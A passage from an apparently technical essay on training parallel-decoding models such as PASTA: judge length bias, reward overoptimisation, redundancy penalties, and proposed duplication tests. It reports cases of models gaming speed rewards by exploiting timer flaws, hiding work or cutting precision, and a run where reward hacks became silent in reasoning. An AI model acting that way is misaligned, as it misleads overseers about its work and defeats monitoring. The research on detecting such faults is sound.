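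Their length-controlled win rate adjusts for this. A statistical model predicts each verdict from the two systems, the difference in length and the difficulty of the question. Setting the difference in length to zero then gives an estimate of how often the system would win at equal length. In simplified form:

log-odds of winning = effect of quality + effect of length

Suppose a system wins 60% of its comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and its extra length contributes 0.50 to that log-odds. At equal length, the log-odds would be −0.09, a win rate of 48%. With this correction, the concise version in the experiment scored 41.9% and the verbose version scored 51.6%, a much smaller gap than without it.

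Jin and colleagues used length-controlled win rates in PASTA's final evaluation, but they describe no such correction for the Gemini ratings used in training. A preference for longer answers in those ratings may have kept answers from becoming too short, but it could also have rewarded duplicates that are not on the critical path.

The invented answers A and C show how little bias this would take. C is about twice as long as A because of its three duplicate branches, and the judge gave it a quality of 0.9 against A's 1.0. The quality score is roughly the odds of winning a comparison. At λ = 2, C scores higher than A if a preference for length multiplies C's odds by 1.22, which would raise a 50% win rate to 55%. At λ = 8, a rise from 50% to 53% is enough. A higher quality weight therefore protects better against answers that are too short, but makes the score more sensitive to this bias.

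The shift from 50% to 64.3% in the experiment was much larger, although some of the extra text in the verbose answers may have been useful. Length control can't distinguish useful detail from repetition, because it removes the average effect of length in either case.

### Over-optimising the judge's ratings

A model can also learn to exploit a judge's other errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. When they optimised answers against a small model, that model's ratings kept rising, while the large model's ratings rose at first and then fell.

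For best-of-n sampling, they found that the true score followed

true score = d · (a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The constants a and b depend on the judge, and the true score peaks at d = a / 2b.

Comparing PASTA's training with best-of-n sampling gives a rough idea of how strongly it optimised the model. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the original model of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10. If the first round of preference optimisation reproduced best-of-ten exactly, and the second did the same starting from the improved model, the result would match the best of 100 original answers, with a divergence of 3.6. Each further round would add about 2.3. PASTA's unfinished second round was therefore fairly mild optimisation, and its results are weak evidence of what five or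 ten rounds would do.

A judge's random mistakes favour repetition in some pairs and oppose it in others, so they mostly cancel out over 87,000 pairs. But if the judge consistently prefers longer answers, the model can learn that preference as easily as it learns a real improvement, and training on more pairs from the same judge would only make it learn the preference more reliably.

The problem also occurs when training on fixed pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three methods that learn directly from preference pairs, including IPO, the source of PASTA's preference term. Quality often began to fall before the model had completed one pass through the data. PASTA's trade-off between speed and quality was still improving when training stopped, so there is no sign that it had reached the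 point where quality starts to fall.

The speed half of PASTA's score is less vulnerable to over-optimisation, because a program calculates it from token counts. Over-optimising against the judge therefore mainly affects repetition off the critical path.

### Faults that appear after the pairs were made

The answers in a preference pair come from the model as it was at the start of the round, so if training causes a new fault, the pairs contain few or no examples of it.

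Suppose 0.1% of the starting model's answers contain one kind of short duplicate. At least one such answer would appear among the ten samples for about 1% of prompts, or roughly 870 of PASTA's 87,000. Even if it were the worst of the ten in half of those cases, it would be the rejected answer in only 0.5% of pairs. If the fault then spread to 5% of answers during training, this would barely affect the loss. If ten new answers were sampled for each prompt, the fault would appear in at least one of them for 40% of prompts. Fresh pairs therefore help a great deal, provided that the score penalises the fault.

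Repetition can also appear late in training without any reward for it. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used reinforcement learning to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The reward depended on whether a kernel worked and how fast it ran. Longer training often made the model produce repetitive, nonsensical text. The model had several turns to improve each kernel, and the nonsense started in the last turn and spread to earlier ones as training continued.

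The model normally began its reasoning with "Okay" and a comma, but after about 48 training steps it increasingly used odd variants, an early warning of the nonsense that followed about 15 steps later. Baronio and colleagues tried penalising the model for moving away from the original, but this slowed learning without making training more stable. Limiting the size of each update and changing how the loss handled length delayed the problem until step 100.

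PASTA's loss also ties the model to its starting point, though in a different way, and almost everything else about its training is different. The result is still a reason to check for repetition after every round instead of assuming that further training can only reduce it.

### Penalising repetition directly

PASTA's score did not measure repetition. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (Zhen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured it in models that reason about mathematics in a single sequence, and trained them to repeat themselves less. The paper treated repetition before the first correct answer separately from repetition after it.

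External redundancy is everything the model writes after it first states the correct answer:

external redundancy = 1 − (tokens up to the first correct answer) / (all tokens)

Internal redundancy occurs before that point, when the model repeats itself without making progress. To estimate it, a program divides the text into overlapping windows, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity between neighbouring windows. Some similarity is normal because each step builds on the last.

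In training, a wrong answer earned nothing. A correct answer's reward was multiplied by one factor for each kind of redundancy. The external factor was 1 minus the external redundancy, so an answer that spent half its length on unnecessary checking lost half its reward. The internal factor worked more like a threshold:

internal factor = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−20 · (similarity − 0.7)))

It is 0.98 at a similarity of 0.5, 0.88 at 0.6, 0.5 at 0.7 and only 0.12 at 0.8.

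With both penalties, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 41.3% less on average over three sets of mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose on all three. A model with seven billion parameters wrote 40.1% less, but its accuracy fell by 0.2 and 1.4 points on the two easier sets and rose by 0.9 points on the hardest.

Zhen and colleagues also tested methods that only encourage shorter text. ThinkPrune cuts off answers at a fixed limit during training, and Laser-DE gives a bonus to correct answers below a target length. The table shows results for the smaller model, with similarity multiplied by 100.

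| Training | MATH500: tokens | Similarity | External redundancy | AIME24: tokens | Similarity | External redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3,549 | 77.5 | 55.2% | 8,681 | 71.4 | 28.6% |
| ThinkPrune | 2,101 | 73.2 | 39.8% | 6,431 | 75.2 | 21.0% |
| Laser-DE | 2,282 | 78.0 | 36.3% | 7,268 | 73.5 | 22.2% |
| Both penalties | 1,505 | 51.0 | 7.9% | 6,077 | 72.5 | 10.9% |

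Laser-DE shortened the MATH500 answers by more than a third, but the remaining reasoning was as repetitive as before by this measure. This weakens the evidence for PASTA's correction, which is also based on length, because an answer can lose many tokens and keep the same proportion of repetition.

The direct penalties greatly reduced internal redundancy on MATH500 but not on the harder AIME24 problems, where the gain came from less text after the answer and somewhat less before it. A correction that works on easy problems may therefore do little to reduce internal redundancy on hard ones.

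When Zhen and colleagues used only the external penalty, answers became shorter early in training and then longer again. Adding the internal penalty stopped this rebound. External redundancy is a share of the total text, so a model can reduce it by writing more before the answer. ThreadWeaver's speed bonus has the same weakness, since it also depends on a share of the text.

In a further experiment, the researchers applied the penalties one after the other. After 160 steps with the external penalty, only 9% of the text came after the correct answer, and accuracy had hardly changed. When they then added the internal penalty and pushed similarity down, accuracy fell, most sharply on AIME24. Some text that looks repetitive evidently helps the model get from one step to the next. In parallel decoding, a branch may likewise restate a fact because what follows depends on it, so removing all overlap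 could do harm.

### Whether brevity carries over to new tasks

Zhen and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, then tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The models wrote much less on both and stayed competitive in accuracy. This is the closest available evidence that this kind of correction transfers, but the test measured length and accuracy, so it does not show whether the remaining text was less repetitive.

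Moonshot reported a similar result in *Kimi K2.5* with a method called Toggle, which alternates between two training phases at regular intervals. In one phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget. In the other, the model can write up to the normal maximum. The budget for each problem comes from the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training, and it applies only once the model solves that problem often enough.

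Toggle reduced the output of Moonshot's K2 Thinking model by 25 to 30% on average with little effect on performance. The model also made substantially fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations, though Moonshot gave no figure. After training only on mathematics and programming, the model also wrote less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and its scores fell slightly.

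The savings were less uniform in the later K2.5 model, whose training also included a reward for staying within a budget. It used fewer tokens than K2 Thinking on six of seven benchmarks but more on GPQA Diamond (14,000 against 13,000). The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence against transfer.

Moonshot alternated the phases because models trained under strict token budgets often failed to use extra tokens when they later had them, and kept cutting their reasoning short on problems that needed more. A parallel model that has learned to save time on everyday questions might similarly write branches that are too short for a difficult one.

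Baronio and colleagues had a much worse result when they added a length penalty while training a 14-billion-parameter model, not the one they released, on GPU kernels. After ten steps, the model no longer wrote out any reasoning, and its reward collapsed.

They did not establish the cause. Writing kernels may have been so hard for this model that most attempts failed, leaving length as the main difference between them. Both successful methods guard against that. Zhen and colleagues gave every wrong answer zero, and Toggle enforces its budget only on problems the model can already solve. PASTA's score has no comparable condition, so an answer keeps its full speed score however badly the judge rates it.

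All these experiments used problems with answers that a program can check. Zhen and colleagues point out that an open-ended answer has no single sentence after which everything is redundant, and most of PASTA's test questions were open-ended. Zhen and colleagues' similarity measure would also need changes, since it compares neighbouring passages and can miss an argument repeated in different words. For a parallel answer, it would have to compare each branch with every other branch.

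### When the target is measured speed

Experience with GPU kernels suggests that rewarding speed directly does not avoid the weaknesses of judges and proxy measures. Writing a faster kernel is similar to parallel decoding in that both must give the right result in less time.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the measured speed of its programs as the reward. The model exploited a flaw in the timing method that made its programs appear 18 times as fast, although the computation was no faster. Li and colleagues warned that detecting such behaviour often takes careful human inspection.

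In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA had AI agents speed up 235 computations taken from real models. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming the evaluation. Some hid work from the timer or reused stored results. The most common fault was saving time by calculating with less numerical precision than the task required.

PASTA's model had far less opportunity to interfere with the measurement, because it wrote only text and tags while a separate program counted the steps. Its closest equivalent to reducing precision would be answering faster by leaving out useful detail. The risk of interference is greater for swarms of agents, which can run programs and may share a machine with the software that times them.

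### Faults that become harder to see

A penalty can also change how a fault looks without making it less common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which training pressure reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

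During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more frequent in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant.

If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who relied on the model's reasoning to find hacks would have seen the number fall slightly, from 89 to 80, while the number of silent hacks quadrupled.

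The comparison with PASTA is imperfect because Google's run penalised a description of the fault, whereas PASTA's score penalises some of the repetition itself. Every token on the critical path adds a step, so the speed term still penalises repetition there when it is reworded.

The risk off the critical path is closer to the one Google found. The judge can mark down only the repetition it detects, and the same point made with different examples in two branches is harder to detect than a repeated sentence. Training on such ratings could therefore replace repeated sentences with repeated points, and a program that counted shared phrases would report an improvement. Training directly on a count of shared phrases would make this more likely, as Qian and colleagues found when they rewarded differences in wording and were dissatisfied with the results.

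### A test for parallel decoding

Researchers could answer most of these questions by counting duplicates at several points in a model's training. A suitable measure is

duplication rate = (tokens in statements that repeat another part of the answer) / T

A judge model would split each branch into statements and look for the same content in the other branches and the main thread. To measure how much paraphrased repetition the judge misses, the researchers could plant reworded duplicates and count how many it finds. People should also check a sample of its decisions.

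The count should separate repetition that delays the answer from repetition that only adds computation. One way to do this is to delete the repeated statements and recalculate the critical path. The invented answer C has a duplication rate of 48%, but removing its duplicates shortens the critical path only from 130 tokens to 120.

The length of the critical path after correction depends on which copies are deleted. Answer B has three branches of 280 tokens that each cover nearly the whole answer. Keeping one branch and deleting the other two leaves the critical path at 300 tokens. Keeping a different third of the content in each branch reduces it to about 113 tokens, and this method gives the better estimate of the time lost to repetition.

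Some repetition is normal, so the test needs a baseline. Researchers could divide a sequential model's answers at similar places and measure the overlap between the pieces. They could also remove the repeated statements and have people compare the two versions. If an answer is worse without the repetition, the repetition was probably useful.

The main comparisons would be these:

| Model and task | What the duplication rate would show |
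|---|---|
| Before and after preference optimisation, on the original kind of question | Whether the correction removed repetition or only shortened the answers |
| The same two models on mathematics, programming and long documents | Whether the correction carries over to new tasks |
| After each of several more rounds, with newly sampled pairs | Whether repetition keeps falling, levels off or returns in another form |
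| The corrected model after ordinary fine-tuning on new tagged examples | Whether imitation brings the fault back |
| The corrected model after fine-tuning on text without tags | Whether the correction survives training that has nothing to do with branches |

AlpacaEval's 805 questions would be enough for the first row. If the duplication rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, the standard error of the average is 0.7 points, so the test could detect a fall from 10% to 7%. Mathematics and programming would need question sets of similar size.

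If the speed term caused most of the improvement, repetition on the critical path should fall sharply while short duplicates in other branches remain or increase. If both kinds of repetition fall, the judge's ratings probably helped as well. A repetition rate that is low on everyday questions but high on mathematics would suggest that the model had learned to divide familiar kinds of answer but not to avoid overlap in general.

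Before any training, and with less compute, researchers can measure how often the rejected answer in PASTA's preference pairs contains more duplication than the preferred one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for a similar measurement, of which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If the rejected answer contains more duplication in about 50% of pairs, the pairs put almost no pressure on repetition, whatever their effect on speed. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of this share is about 1.6 percentage points. Counting short duplicates separately would show whether the score discourages them, ignores them or, through the judge's preference for length, encourages them.
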